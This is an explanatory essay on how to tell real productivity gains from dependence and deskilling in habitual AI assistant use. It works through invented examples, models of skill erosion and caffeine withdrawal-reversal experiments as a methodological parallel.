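# Separating real productivity gains from dependence in habitual AI assistant use

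## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

AI assistants are programs, most of them built on large language models, that write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks on request. Since late 2022 they have become a normal part of office work, and researchers have tried to measure how much they help. Researchers usually compare work done with an assistant to work done without one. This comparison is hard to interpret when participants have used an assistant every day for months, because the habit may have changed how well they work unaided.

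A programmer has used an AI assistant every working day for a year. To find out what the subscription is worth, her manager gives her two weeks of similar bug fixes, the first week with the assistant and the second without it. She finishes ten fixes in the first week and six in the second. The assistant seems to add four fixes a week.

Perhaps it does, but the six comes from her first week without a tool she had used for a year, and the manager would see the same ten and six under several explanations. She may always have managed about six unaided, in which case the extra four are help from the tool. She may be slow only temporarily, because her routines depend on a chat window she no longer has, and could be back at eight within a month. She may have lost some of her ability to trace a fault through code, having hardly done it by hand since last year. Each of these may also be partly true.

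METR (2026), a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, encountered developers like this programmer in an experiment that began in August 2025. Software developers listed their upcoming tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. One participant said that doing too much the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber. The remark fits all the explanations above. Working without AI may feel slow because AI is faster, even for people who have never relied on it, but a developer who has stopped working without it may also be out of practice.

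### Performance with and without the assistant

*Assisted performance* is how well a person does a task with the AI assistant available, and *unassisted performance* is how well the same person does it with no AI. Similarly, one could compare how long a driver takes to reach an unfamiliar address with and without a navigation app. Performance can mean speed, accuracy or quality, as long as the same measure is used for both.

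The *on–off gap* is a habitual user's performance with assistance minus the same user's performance without it shortly after access ends. The gap is four fixes a week for the programmer and, for the driver, the 15 minutes lost to wrong turns when the phone stops working.

The *net benefit* is a habitual user's assisted performance minus what that person would achieve unaided had the habit never formed. For the driver, the comparison is with how well she would navigate today if she had kept reading maps. If the programmer would now manage eight fixes a week had she never taken up the assistant, her net benefit is two fixes a week, half of the on–off gap. Nobody can observe the figure of eight, because she did take up the assistant. Researchers have to estimate it from other people, which causes most of the difficulty.

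The two quantities are useful for different decisions. A manager planning for an outage needs the on–off gap, since it is what the firm loses if the service fails tomorrow. To decide whether new staff should take up the habit, the manager needs the net benefit.

### Withdrawal effects and offset effects

Pharmacologists have a fairly exact account of what happens when a habitual user stops taking a drug. *Dependence, withdrawal and rebound of CNS drugs* (Lerner and Klein, 2019), a review of drugs that act on the nervous system, explains that the body adjusts to regular use in ways that gradually restore normal function despite the drug's presence, so the same dose has less effect. When the drug stops, these adjustments remain and, with no drug to counteract them, produce effects opposite to the drug's. In one study the review cites, people with insomnia took the sedative alprazolam for seven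 days. By then it had lost about 40% of its effect, and stopping it abruptly caused rebound insomnia, meaning sleep worse than before treatment.

*Tolerance* means that the same amount of a drug, or of assistance, brings less benefit as use becomes habitual. People who salt their food heavily, for example, come to taste the usual pinch less. The benefit of an AI assistant could shrink in a similar way if its user checked the output carefully in the first month but barely at all by the twelfth.

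A *withdrawal effect* is a temporary worsening below the never-user level after use stops. For example, a coffee drinker who quits gets a headache that people who never drink coffee don't get, and it goes away within a few days. An *offset effect* is the lasting loss of the direct help once use stops, with no dip below the never-user level. For example, when someone stops wearing reading glasses, print looks as blurred as it would if they had never had glasses, and it is still blurred a month later.

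Performance drops on the first day in both cases, so telling them apart also requires knowing how well a comparable person who has never used an assistant performs, and how well the user performs some weeks later.

*Withdrawal reversal* is an apparent benefit that only removes the harm of going without, as when a cup of coffee cures a headache caused by missing the previous one. If withdrawal partly explains why the programmer made only six fixes without the assistant, then part of her return to ten when she gets it back is withdrawal reversal. A *washout* is a period without the drug or tool before testing, long enough for withdrawal effects to fade.

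It is an open question whether giving up an AI assistant produces a withdrawal effect in this sense. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. Some now found it a chore to compose search keywords, and one put tasks off until the study was over. The researchers attributed these difficulties to working routines that had formed around the tool, and explicitly not to a decline in skill. The difficulties could well fade as old routines return, but the study cannot settle the question because it lasted only four days and had no comparison group of people who had never used language models.

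### Deskilling and foregone learning

*Deskilling* is a lasting decline in a skill through lack of practice. For example, someone who spoke good French at twenty may, without practice, be unable to order dinner in it at forty. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news report in the journal *Nature*, describes accountants who had relied on an automated (non-AI) accounting system for more than a decade. Once the system was gone, it turned out that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

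*Foregone learning* is skill a person never gained because the AI did the work that would have taught it. A child whose parents always tie their laces reaches school unable to tie them, but hasn't lost a skill. Lenharo also reports a trial in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about the task afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group had learned less of the new material. In medicine, Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, uses the term "never-skilling" for this, and the review *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* uses "upskilling inhibition". Greengrass and the commentary *AI In Dental Education* also use "mis-skilling" for absorbing faulty reasoning from wrong AI output.

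The distinction affects how these harms can be measured. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as a retrospective harm and the most visible of the three, because the person did better on an earlier test. Foregone learning keeps a person's score from rising rather than lowering it, so detecting it requires a comparison with a similar person who did learn.

In the table below, which uses invented figures, the programmer completes ten fixes a week with the assistant and six in her first week without it, whichever explanation is true.

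| Explanation | Her unaided output a year ago | First week off | Two months off | Similar programmer who never took it up, today | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset effect alone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Withdrawal effect | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Deskilling | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Foregone learning | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The table simplifies one thing. Two months of unaided work is also two months of practice, so a programmer who had lost some skill would probably regain part of it, and her results would look more like the withdrawal row. A withdrawal effect fades with time whether or not she practices, while a rusty skill needs practice to recover. Since working unaided gives her both time and practice, recovery on the job doesn't distinguish the two.

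Real findings are open to the same doubt. After Polish endoscopy centers began using an AI system to spot precancerous growths, experienced doctors found such growths in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they did without it. A commentary in the journal that published the study took this as the first real-world clinical evidence consistent with deskilling. But the researchers who ran the study, quoted by Lenharo, suggested that doctors may become less motivated and less focused without the AI, which is different from losing the skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts a further objection from critics, that the patients before and after the AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection.

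*Cognitive offloading* is using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, a calculator or an AI, to reduce mental work. Offloading may be harmless, but deskilling and foregone learning are possible consequences. Greengrass points out that people who hand over recalling or ranking can also stop judging whether the answer is good enough.

*Dependence*, finally, is a state in which habitual use has made unassisted performance worse, or working without the tool more unpleasant, than it would otherwise be. Someone who once slept well in silence and now lies awake unless the radio is on has become dependent on the radio. A withdrawal effect, deskilling and foregone learning would each count as dependence, but an offset effect alone would not. Other writers use the word more loosely. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues,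 2026) uses it to mean that a tool has become part of someone's routine because it is useful, which could be true of a programmer whose unaided ability is intact. The paper distinguishes dependence from overreliance, which is trusting a system's output more than it deserves.

### The vocabulary of experiments

In a *randomized trial*, researchers randomly assign people to receive a treatment or not, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. The *control group* does not get the treatment, and its results show what would have happened without it. In the trial of 52 engineers, the control group could search the web and read instructions but had no AI assistant. Researchers can also randomize tasks instead of people, as in METR's experiment, but then the same developers work under both conditions and nobody in the study represents the never-user.

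In a *crossover* trial, each person goes through both conditions in random order, so each person's results can be compared with their own. *Should Coffee Consumers Not Have Their Habitual Morning Coffee* (Pitsikas, Nguyen and Blokland, 2026) tested 30 regular coffee drinkers this way in two sessions a week apart, one after their usual morning coffee and one after no coffee since 6 p.m. the day before. It also tested 25 people who drank at most one cup a day, as a rough stand-in for people who never drink coffee.

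A *placebo* is an imitation of the treatment without its active ingredient, such as decaffeinated coffee in an identical cup. *Blinding* means keeping participants, and ideally the staff who test them, from knowing who received which. Both guard against the effects of expectation, which can be strong. According to the review *Caffeine as a context-dependent metabolic, perceptual, and recovery modulator in exercise*, decaffeinated coffee presented as regular coffee can ease withdrawal symptoms in coffee drinkers who have gone without. The coffee drinkers in the crossover trial knew whether they had had their coffee. A programmer will also always know whether the assistant is on, and there is no obvious placebo for it.

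*Cohen's d* is a standardized effect size, used to compare results measured in different units. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around the average. If programmers' weekly output has a standard deviation of four fixes and an assistant raises the average by two, the effect has a d of 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In a crossover, researchers often divide by the spread of the individual changes instead. On a test of matching symbols to numbers, the regular coffee drinkers scored 88.6 with their coffee and 88.4 without, a negligible effect with a d of 0.024.

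### Why the question comes from drug research

In many caffeine trials, regular coffee drinkers go without caffeine overnight, and in the morning some receive caffeine and others a placebo. Those who receive caffeine do better. However, caffeine withdrawal causes headache, fatigue and difficulty concentrating, and Pitsikas and colleagues note that these symptoms generally begin within 12 hours, so withdrawal can start overnight and still be present during the morning test. We therefore can't tell from the result alone whether the caffeine lifted people above their normal level or returned them to it.

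Randomization and blinding do not solve this problem, because it comes from the state of the people who get the placebo. The problem is also easy to overlook. *The Caffeinated Brain Part 1*, a review of 63 studies of caffeine and the brain's electrical responses, found that most had required habitual users to abstain for 10 to 24 hours and that only six had directly examined withdrawal reversal. The distortion may also affect some measures more than others. In the crossover trial, a night without coffee slowed reaction times but had no detectable effect on memory.

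The programmer's week without her assistant resembles the coffee drinker's morning on placebo only in study design. The comparison does not assume that AI is addictive or acts on the brain as a drug does. Even with drugs, dependence and addiction are separate, and Lerner and Klein stress that patients can become dependent on medicines that nobody abuses. Among the 119 software practitioners whom de Souza Santos and colleagues surveyed, most described relying on language models because the tools made them productive, and reports that resembled addiction were less common. Habitual AI use may have no withdrawal effect. If programmers still fix six bugs a week after two months without an assistant, and so do comparable colleagues who never used one, then the tool's help accounts for the whole gap of four.

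## How a comparison with and without AI can overstate a gain

In an invented example, an insurance clerk who has used an AI assistant every working day for a year settles 12 claims a day with it. On her first day without it she settles 8, and after four weeks without it she settles 9.5. A colleague with the same training and experience who has never used the assistant settles 10. The example shows how a comparison of work with and without AI can go wrong, and by how much.

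Let Y(history, access) stand for performance. History is H for a habitual user or N for a never-user, and access is 1 with the assistant or 0 without it. The clerk's 12 claims are Y(H,1), her 8 claims are Y(H,0), and her colleague's 10 are Y(N,0). Then:

- on–off gap = Y(H,1) − Y(H,0) = 12 − 8 = 4
- net benefit = Y(H,1) − Y(N,0) = 12 − 10 = 2

The gap exceeds the net benefit by Y(N,0) − Y(H,0), which is 10 − 8 = 2. An employer who treats the gap as the value of the habit therefore counts four extra claims a day instead of two. The size of this error does not depend on how good the assistant is, because Y(H,1) appears in both quantities and cancels when we subtract one from the other. If a better version let the clerk settle 15 claims a day, the gap would be 7 and the net benefit 5, so the error would still be 2.

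### Temporary and lasting losses

Over four weeks without the assistant, the clerk's output rises from 8 to 9.5 claims a day. That recovery of 1.5 claims is the temporary part of the overstatement. It would include a withdrawal effect, and also a passing loss of persistence, which *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports from randomized experiments. She still processes 0.5 fewer claims a day than her colleague, and this lasting part consists of deskilling and foregone learning. Her record from before she started using the assistant would help distinguish the two. If she processed 10 claims a day then, that would point to deskilling, while 9.5 would point to foregone learning.

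The four-week cutoff is rough, because some of the 1.5 may be skill regained through practice and the remaining 0.5 may still be shrinking. How much of the 1.5 is regained skill depends on how fast lost skill returns. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026), a mathematical model of AI use and expertise, assumes that half of a loss comes back after about 2.3 years of unaided work. At that rate the clerk would make up only about 2% of her shortfall in four weeks, and nearly all of the 1.5 would have to be a passing disturbance. For practice alone to explain her recovery, the shortfall would have to halve every two weeks. But the 2.3 years is an assumption, not a measurement, and skill at filling in a form may return much sooner than the judgment to refuse a doubtful claim.

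The net benefit also depends heavily on the choice of colleague. If people who avoid AI are naturally faster by one claim a day, the right comparison for the clerk is 9 claims a day, and her net benefit is 3. The on–off gap does not have this problem because it compares her with herself.

A colleague's output may also depend on how AI has affected her coworkers. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, describe a paper by Bondi and Johnson that considers both the skill users lose and what workers learn from each other. It argues that standard estimates overstate AI's net effect on productivity. Suppose the colleague used to pick up tricks from the clerk, who no longer has any to pass on. Then the colleague's 10 is lower than it would have been in an office without AI, so even a comparison with her overstates the gain from AI.

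### When using AI teaches

The on–off gap can also understate the benefit. If the clerk reads the assistant's explanations and remembers them, a year of use may leave her better at the job than her colleague even when the assistant is off, which makes Y(H,0) greater than Y(N,0). She may also learn a good deal and still struggle on her first day without it, because her routines have changed. The table gives invented figures for all of these cases.

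| Effect of the habit | With AI | First day without | Four weeks without | Matched never-user | On–off gap | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs some unaided ability | 12 | 8 | 9.5 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Teaches | 12 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Teaches, but stopping disrupts her work | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

The net benefit is 2 in every row, while the gap ranges from 1 to 4. In the bottom row, a temporary loss of 2 outweighs a lasting gain of 1, so the clerk would score lower than her colleague in a test on the first day, even though she has become more skilled than her colleague.

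*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which both found that calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. The paper leaves open whether generative AI will break with this pattern. It might, because an assistant can also decide what to calculate, which a calculator leaves to the student.

### If the assistant is always there

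Many people would say the clerk's 8 claims are irrelevant, because she has the assistant every day and no one judges an accountant by how she would manage without a spreadsheet. *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on repetitive AI-assisted information seeking, traces a philosophical version of this view to the extended mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. According to the thesis, a tool outside the head can be part of a person's thinking. Clark has since argued that AI systems can, in principle, play that role. If he is right, testing the clerk without her assistant leaves out part of her mind.

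The objection has some historical support. Plato condemned writing because he thought people would stop using their memories, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that few people now think literacy has diminished human cognition.

An assistant that never fails would spare the clerk her 8-claim days, as the objection says, but the on–off gap would still overstate the habit's value. Without the habit she would settle 10 claims a day, like her colleague, so the habit is worth 2 claims a day, not 4. If her access really is permanent, she keeps those 2 claims and need not subtract anything for her weaker unaided work.

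If access is not permanent, the question is how much of it she needs. Let p be the share of her work for which the assistant is available. Her average output is 12p + 8(1 − p), while her colleague settles 10 claims whatever happens. The habit pays when

12p + 8(1 − p) > 10,

which means when p is greater than one half. In general, the break-even share is the overstatement divided by the on–off gap, here 2/4.

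Ordinary outages will rarely push p that low. If the assistant is down 1% of the time, the clerk averages 11.96. But p also falls when she visits a customer, answers a question in a meeting, handles files her company doesn't allow AI to access, or moves to an employer that has no assistant.

The timing of the interruptions also matters. The clerk's output is 8 only at the start of an interruption, so scattered single days without the assistant reduce her output the most. If she has long spells without it and mostly works at 9.5, the break-even share drops to one fifth. The share rises if claims matter more on the days without the assistant, for example because the storm that floods customers' houses also takes down the network. She completes 2 more claims than her colleague on a day with the assistant and 2 fewer on a first day without it. If a claim matters five times as much on the days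 without it, she needs the assistant for five sixths of her work to break even.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm with a similar choice over two periods. Its AI system outperforms the workers but sometimes fails, and they must then do the task themselves. Keeping them involved in the work reduces output now but preserves skill the firm may need later. The model treats the AI's capability and reliability separately. For the clerk, a more capable assistant raises her output with AI above 12, and a more reliable one raises p. Either improvement favors the habit, unless it also leads her to hand over more of her work. If that lowered her first-day output without AI from 8 to 4, she would need the assistant for three quarters of her work, instead of half, to break even.

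The availability calculation assumes that the 12 stays fixed and that the clerk's only choices are to use AI habitually or not at all. If she worked by hand every Friday, she might keep most of the benefit and never fall to 8.

Another answer to the objection applies even when p is 1. An assistant sometimes misreads a policy, and somebody has to notice. If the clerk loses the skill to settle claims herself, she may also stop catching the assistant's mistakes, and then Y(H,1) falls too. Suppose her correct claims drop from 12 to 11 a day. Her net benefit is then 1, and if they drop below 10, the habit makes her less productive every day, even when the assistant is running normally.

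A sound measurement of Y(H,1) already includes this damage, so subtracting it again would count it twice. A study can miss the damage if it measures her assisted work in the first few months, before the skill has faded, or counts settled claims without checking how many she settled wrongly.

This answer assumes that the quality of the work still depends on the clerk's judgment, that she needs the fading skill to check drafts, and that checking gives her too little practice to maintain it. But a clerk who reviews a dozen drafts a day may well become a better reviewer. And if the assistant rarely makes a mistake that she would have caught before, her loss of skill makes little difference.

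How well people can judge the result depends largely on what they hand over to AI. *Doom Researching* distinguishes three kinds of offloading. In assistive offloading, a researcher has AI look up a reference or convert a unit but keeps the intellectual judgment. In substitutive offloading, AI summarizes the literature and the researcher does not read it. In disruptive offloading, AI also decides which questions matter and what to conclude. Someone who only has AI look up references remains well able to judge the result, while someone who has left the conclusions to AI for years has had little practice at judging them.

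Workers may also want to be able to work well without AI for reasons that an employer's output doesn't reflect. Caosun and Aral mention side projects, the wish to understand things independently and the freedom to change jobs. A programmer in a city with many employers has more to lose if their skills fade than one in a town with one main employer.

### Models of skill under AI use

Economists and computer scientists have begun to write down how skill and AI use affect each other over time. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker with skill S hands a share u of the work to AI and produces

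output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u.

The term (1 − u)S is the work she still does herself. The rest comes from the tool: α is what it contributes whoever uses it, β is how much the result gains from the user's skill, and γ makes further delegation less productive, because people hand over the easiest tasks first. Skill changes at the rate

dS/dt = κ[M(1 − u) − S],

where M is the skill she would reach with full practice and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. A worker who gives half of her work to AI drifts toward half of her potential.

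The clerk's figures fit these equations if β = 1, meaning the tool adds the same amount for everyone, and if it adds 4 claims a day when she gives it a fifth of her work. She starts with a skill of 10 and settles 14 claims a day. Her skill then drifts toward 8 and her output toward 12. The on–off gap stays at 4, while the net benefit falls from 4 to 2. Her employer could repeat the comparison every month without noticing this drop. If β is below 1, the gap widens as using the tool erodes her skill, so the tool looks more valuable.

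Trials with people who are new to AI avoid the on–off problem, because the comparison group has no habit to lose. But with the κ that Caosun and Aral use, half of the drift takes 2.3 years, so by the same arithmetic a three-month trial would measure nearly the full 4 claims and end before most of the decline to 2.

Caosun and Aral show that the net benefit can turn negative even when the person who decides on AI use foresees the loss of skill. With the values from one of their illustrations and an α of 1, output rises by about 11% on adoption but eventually settles about 1.6% below its level without AI. Adoption still looks worthwhile because the gains come early and the decision-maker gives less weight to later losses. In another example, a manager with a three-year horizon chooses to use AI for 26% of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. The manager's choice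 leaves the worker with 14% less skill in the long run.

These results assume, as Caosun and Aral acknowledge, that using AI always reduces practice and never teaches anything. That rules out the lower rows of the table above. Their model also has no withdrawal effect, since unaided output equals skill from the moment the AI is turned off. This matters for a test they propose, which compares heavy users' work during an outage with their own earlier work or with that of colleagues who rely less on AI. In a one-day outage, the clerk would fall 2 claims behind her colleague, and a researcher using the model would attribute the whole gap to lost skill, even though it would shrink by 1.5 claims within a month.

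In Aouad and colleagues' model, people choose how hard to work. Better assistance leads them to try less, which slows their growth in skill. More assistance can then lower productivity in the long run, even though it helps at any given level of skill. They liken this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. AI helps both weak and strong clerks, but it also increases the number of weak ones. They also show that unreliable AI can do harm without any loss of skill. People put in less effort because they expect good output, so when the AI fails, they haven't done enough work themselves to make up for it. Under some assumptions about diminishing returns, making an AI more capable without making it fail less often lowers average productivity.

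*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models people who delegate more when AI does better than they do. They then practice less and fall further behind, so they delegate even more. The reverse happens to people who outperform the AI. If the amount of delegation never changed, skill would settle at a single level. When delegation responds to results, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with complete delegation. A small difference at the start can determine which one a person reaches. *The AI Skill Trap* describes a similar point, after several periods of heavy use, from which it is hard to recover. When Huang and Vishnoi let people in their model learn from the AI's output, the low-skill outcome remains but is milder. If learning from AI is as strong as forgetting, skill settles at half the AI's level instead of zero.

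An early gain from AI always gives way to worse performance than without it, according to a proof that assumes unaided practice eventually brings everyone to perfect performance while the AI stays short of it. Those assumptions may fit a student learning algebra from a mediocre chatbot, but they are much less plausible for work in which AI already outperforms experienced people, where the long-run loss is no longer certain.

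Huang and Vishnoi explain how to test their model. Researchers would give people randomly chosen tasks to do without AI, because the tasks people choose to do by hand may not be typical. They would use the results to estimate the boundary between the two outcomes. If the model is right, people on the heavy-delegation side should delegate more and lose skill over time, but delayed access or some compulsory practice should prevent this for people close to the boundary. A stronger AI should put more people on the low-skill side. A finding that early reliance on AI made no difference to later skill among people who began with equal skill would count against the model.

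### A dynamical model of human and machine ability

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, model general mental ability over decades instead of skill at one job. A dynamical model is a set of equations that give how quickly each quantity changes, based on the present values of all of them. The quantities here are fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), crystallized knowledge (what a person has gained from learning and experience), and machine capability (a combined score for AI).

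In the researchers' equations without AI, reasoning helps people acquire knowledge, and knowledge helps them reason. On a scale like IQ, an illustrative person scores 100 on both at age 20 and, by age 60, about 88 on reasoning and 105 on knowledge. Adding AI changes how much reasoning adds to knowledge, how much knowledge supports reasoning, and how strongly each tends to fade by itself. These effects are weak while AI is far below human ability and grow steeply as it catches up. The researchers used benchmark scores to place a leading AI model at 54% of the human level, where the effects reach 8% of their maximum; at the human level, they would reach half.

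The feedback loop can start when people let AI reason for them and so learn less. Their knowledge settles at a lower level and supports their reasoning less, so their reasoning declines too. Machine capability is then higher relative to theirs, which strengthens AI's effect on them. The spiral slows because the ceiling on machine capability depends partly on human ability and so drops as people decline.

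AI can also strengthen the links, and the outcome depends on how this compares with the faster fading it causes. In one set of scenarios, AI at full strength makes reasoning fade 50% faster but also increases what reasoning adds to knowledge. If that increase is 25%, reasoning ends 5.8 points below its level without AI, and knowledge ends 4.1 points below. If it is 70%, reasoning is still 2.1 points lower than without AI, but knowledge is 3.4 points higher. If it is 120%, reasoning is 2.3 points higher and knowledge is 12.2 points higher.

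With more extreme settings, slow decline can end in collapse if AI at full strength would more than cancel what reasoning adds to knowledge, by about 23%. Past a certain level of machine capability, the equations no longer have a stable state with any knowledge left. Other extreme settings produce 31.5-year cycles in which reasoning swings between about 9 and 43 points, on a scale where 100 is average. Jolakoski and colleagues present the cycles as a structural possibility, and scores that low are a good reason not to read them as a forecast.

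The most testable prediction is the pattern of gains and losses. Researchers could follow students or professionals for several years, regularly measure their reasoning and knowledge without AI, and see whether heavy users decline in both, improve in both, or gain one at the expense of the other. They could use the same data to test whether reasoning predicts later growth in knowledge less strongly among heavy users, as the decline scenario requires. Psychologists who study aging already estimate links of this kind. Jolakoski and colleagues recommend collecting such long-term data because they assumed the sizes of AI's effects rather than estimating them from observations. Until someone estimates those sizes, the thresholds for collapse will depend on guesses.

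The equations also predict that people would recover more slowly from small setbacks as a collapse approached. Jolakoski and colleagues say the model would need to include differences between people and random fluctuations before anyone could use this as a warning sign. Even a well-tested version would apply only to the lasting loss. The model has no variable for whether the AI is switched on, and human ability in the model takes 20 to 60 years to settle after a change, so it cannot describe a clerk who goes from 8 claims to 9.5 in a month.

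## Caffeine experiments that separate benefit from relief of withdrawal

Nobody can observe how the clerk would work today if she had never formed the habit. Researchers who test regular coffee drinkers have the same problem, but they can estimate the missing baseline. Caffeine withdrawal fades within days, so someone who quit several weeks ago can stand in for someone who never had the habit.

Adenosine, a chemical that dampens nerve cell activity, builds up the longer a person stays awake. Caffeine makes people feel more alert by blocking adenosine receptors, mainly the A1 and A2A types. According to *Caffeine in cerebrovascular research*, regular use appears to increase the number and activity of these receptors. This produces tolerance, and when a regular user skips caffeine, adenosine acts more strongly than it did before the habit. Withdrawal symptoms can appear within 12 to 24 hours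 and last two to nine days, so a night of abstinence before an ordinary placebo trial can be enough to start them.

According to the *withdrawal reversal hypothesis*, relief of withdrawal explains nearly all of what regular users gain from caffeine. Rogers, Heatherley and colleagues (2005) drew two predictions from it in *Effects of caffeine and caffeine withdrawal on mood and cognitive performance*. Without caffeine, people who abstained overnight should do worse than people who gave it up weeks ago. Caffeine should help only the overnight abstainers, and raise them to the level of the long-term abstainers but no higher. In the notation used for the clerk, Y(H,1) would equal Y(N,0), with an on–off gap but no net benefit. If caffeine had a net benefit, it would improve performance in both groups.

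### Comparing consumers with non-consumers

The simplest baseline is people who rarely use caffeine and so cannot be in withdrawal. If regular users do worse than this group when they go without caffeine, withdrawal may be the reason, and if they do better when they have it, caffeine may bring a net benefit. Both conclusions are uncertain because people choose whether to drink coffee, and those who do may differ in other ways. In *Habitual coffee intake shapes the gut microbiome and modifies host physiology* (2026), 31 coffee drinkers scored higher than 31 non-drinkers on questionnaires about impulsivity and emotional reactivity. Impulsive people may well respond faster on a test whether or not they have had coffee. The drinkers' scores fell after two weeks without coffee, so the habit may also have caused part of the difference.

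The experiment by Pitsikas and colleagues shows how confusing such a comparison can be. The table gives average reaction times in milliseconds on their three button-pressing tasks.

| Task | Regular drinkers, after coffee | Regular drinkers, no coffee since the evening | Non-regular drinkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a finger when a light comes on | 103 | 116 | 123 |
| Press the button beside the light | 168 | 195 | 134 |
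| Press the button on the opposite side | 181 | 208 | 162 |

Going without coffee slowed the regular drinkers by 13 to 27 milliseconds. But the non-regular drinkers were the slowest on the first task and the fastest on the other two. If non-regular drinkers are the right baseline, coffee gives regular drinkers a net benefit of 20 milliseconds on the first task and a net loss of 34 and 19 milliseconds on the others. More likely, the groups differed in other ways. The regular drinkers had answered an advertisement with the question "Do you need coffee in the morning?", and they took the tests twice, while the others took them once. On individual tasks, the only statistically significant difference between the groups (one larger than chance would readily produce) was the 60-millisecond gap on the second task between non-regular drinkers and regular drinkers without coffee.

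As with memory, abstinence had no detectable effect on the regular drinkers' executive function. The researchers measured this with the Stroop test, in which people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. These results apply only to early withdrawal. The drinkers had gone about 14 hours without coffee, and Pitsikas and colleagues note that symptoms usually peak after 20 to 51 hours.

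Comparisons of this kind have also produced the main evidence against withdrawal reversal. In *Acute effects of caffeine in volunteers with different patterns of regular consumption* (2006), Hewlett and Smith tested 176 volunteers, 56 of whom did not regularly consume caffeine. Everyone abstained from caffeine overnight, and at 8 a.m. the regular consumers showed little sign of withdrawal on the tests. About half of the volunteers then received 1 milligram of caffeine per kilogram of body weight, slightly less than in a cup of instant coffee. Caffeine improved several aspects of performance, often regardless of how much people normally consumed. Because they had found so little sign of withdrawal, Hewlett and Smith concluded that its reversal could not explain the improvements. *Effects of repeated doses of caffeine on performance and alertness* (2007) reached the same conclusion with 120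 volunteers, 36 of them non-consumers. Overnight abstinence had no effect, and caffeine improved vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare or unpredictable signals.

Peter Rogers, who had led the 2005 study, answered such objections in *Caffeine and alertness* (2014). He argued that failing to find a withdrawal effect does not prove there was none, which is only partly convincing. With 120 consumers and 56 non-consumers, Hewlett and Smith had about an 87% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (a d of 0.5), but less than an even chance of detecting a d of 0.3. The timing of their test is a stronger point in Rogers's favor. A volunteer who had a last coffee at 8 p.m. had gone only 12 hours without caffeine, so withdrawal might have barely begun. Regular consumers could also have matched the non-consumers despite mild withdrawal if they were naturally quicker. But if withdrawal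 was too slight to detect at 8 a.m., it is hard to see how reversing it produced a clear improvement soon afterward, unless the people without caffeine got worse during the morning. The study cannot settle the dispute because its design cannot show how the regular consumers would have performed without their habit.

Rogers is more convincing about non-consumers. He accepts that caffeine may make them more alert, but points out that this is not evidence about frequent use, since a drug can help people the first time they take it and do nothing for those who take it daily. The benefit to non-consumers was also uneven in Hewlett and Smith's experiment, where caffeine tended to speed up the reactions of regular consumers and slow down those of non-consumers. Rogers could take this as a sign that only regular consumers have withdrawal effects for caffeine to reverse. Hewlett and Smith object that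 the two groups differed in this way only on abilities that withdrawal had not affected.

### Giving caffeine to people who have already had some

Researchers can also try to prevent withdrawal by pre-dosing, which means letting regular users have caffeine before the experiment begins. For example, everyone might drink a coffee at nine, and 40 minutes later half of them get a second coffee and the others a placebo. If the second coffee still improves performance, it seems to do more than relieve withdrawal.

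The 2007 experiment used a version of this method. Volunteers received caffeine or none at 9:00, caffeine or none again at 9:40, and took the tests at 10:00. The benefits for vigilance and alertness increased with the number of doses. The paper also reanalyzed earlier data from people who had consumed caffeine normally all day, and found that the effect of a further dose did not depend on how long they had gone without caffeine.

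Rogers considers the logic of pre-dosing flawed because the first dose may not fully reverse withdrawal, and the second may only reverse the rest. He is right that a benefit from the second dose does not prove a net benefit. However, one can always suppose that some withdrawal remained, whatever a pre-dosing study finds. His objection also fits poorly with the 2005 paper, in which Rogers and colleagues wrote that caffeine's effect on cognitive performance hardly grows with doses above about 30 milligrams. The first dose in the 2007 experiment was about 70 milligrams for a person weighing 70 kilograms. If 30 milligrams has nearly the full effect, that first dose should have left little withdrawal for the second to reverse.

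A researcher could test whether regular caffeine use improves performance by adding a group who gave up caffeine weeks earlier and comparing them with the twice-dosed users. Without that group, pre-dosing can show that another coffee helps someone who has just had one, but not whether drinking coffee regularly leaves that person better off.

### Having regular users give up caffeine for weeks

In a long-term withdrawal study, all participants are regular users, and some stop for long enough to recover fully. Rogers and colleagues consider this a much better approach than the other two. Since everyone started as a coffee drinker, the groups don't differ in their taste for coffee, and those who stopped are no longer in withdrawal when the test begins.

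In their own study, they recruited 48 students who drank at least three cups of tea or coffee a day. For three weeks they supplied 23 of them with decaffeinated tea and coffee and 25 with the regular kind. They told the students the study was about a change of brands and did not mention caffeine, which should have limited the influence of expectations. Other researchers had suggested that caffeine helps most when people are tired, so the students watched films in the laboratory until 2:30 a.m. before each test session and slept only about five hours. Everyone also abstained from caffeine overnight. The students took a set of tests, drank blackcurrant squash with or without a coffee-sized dose of caffeine, and took the tests again. Two days later they returned for the other drink.

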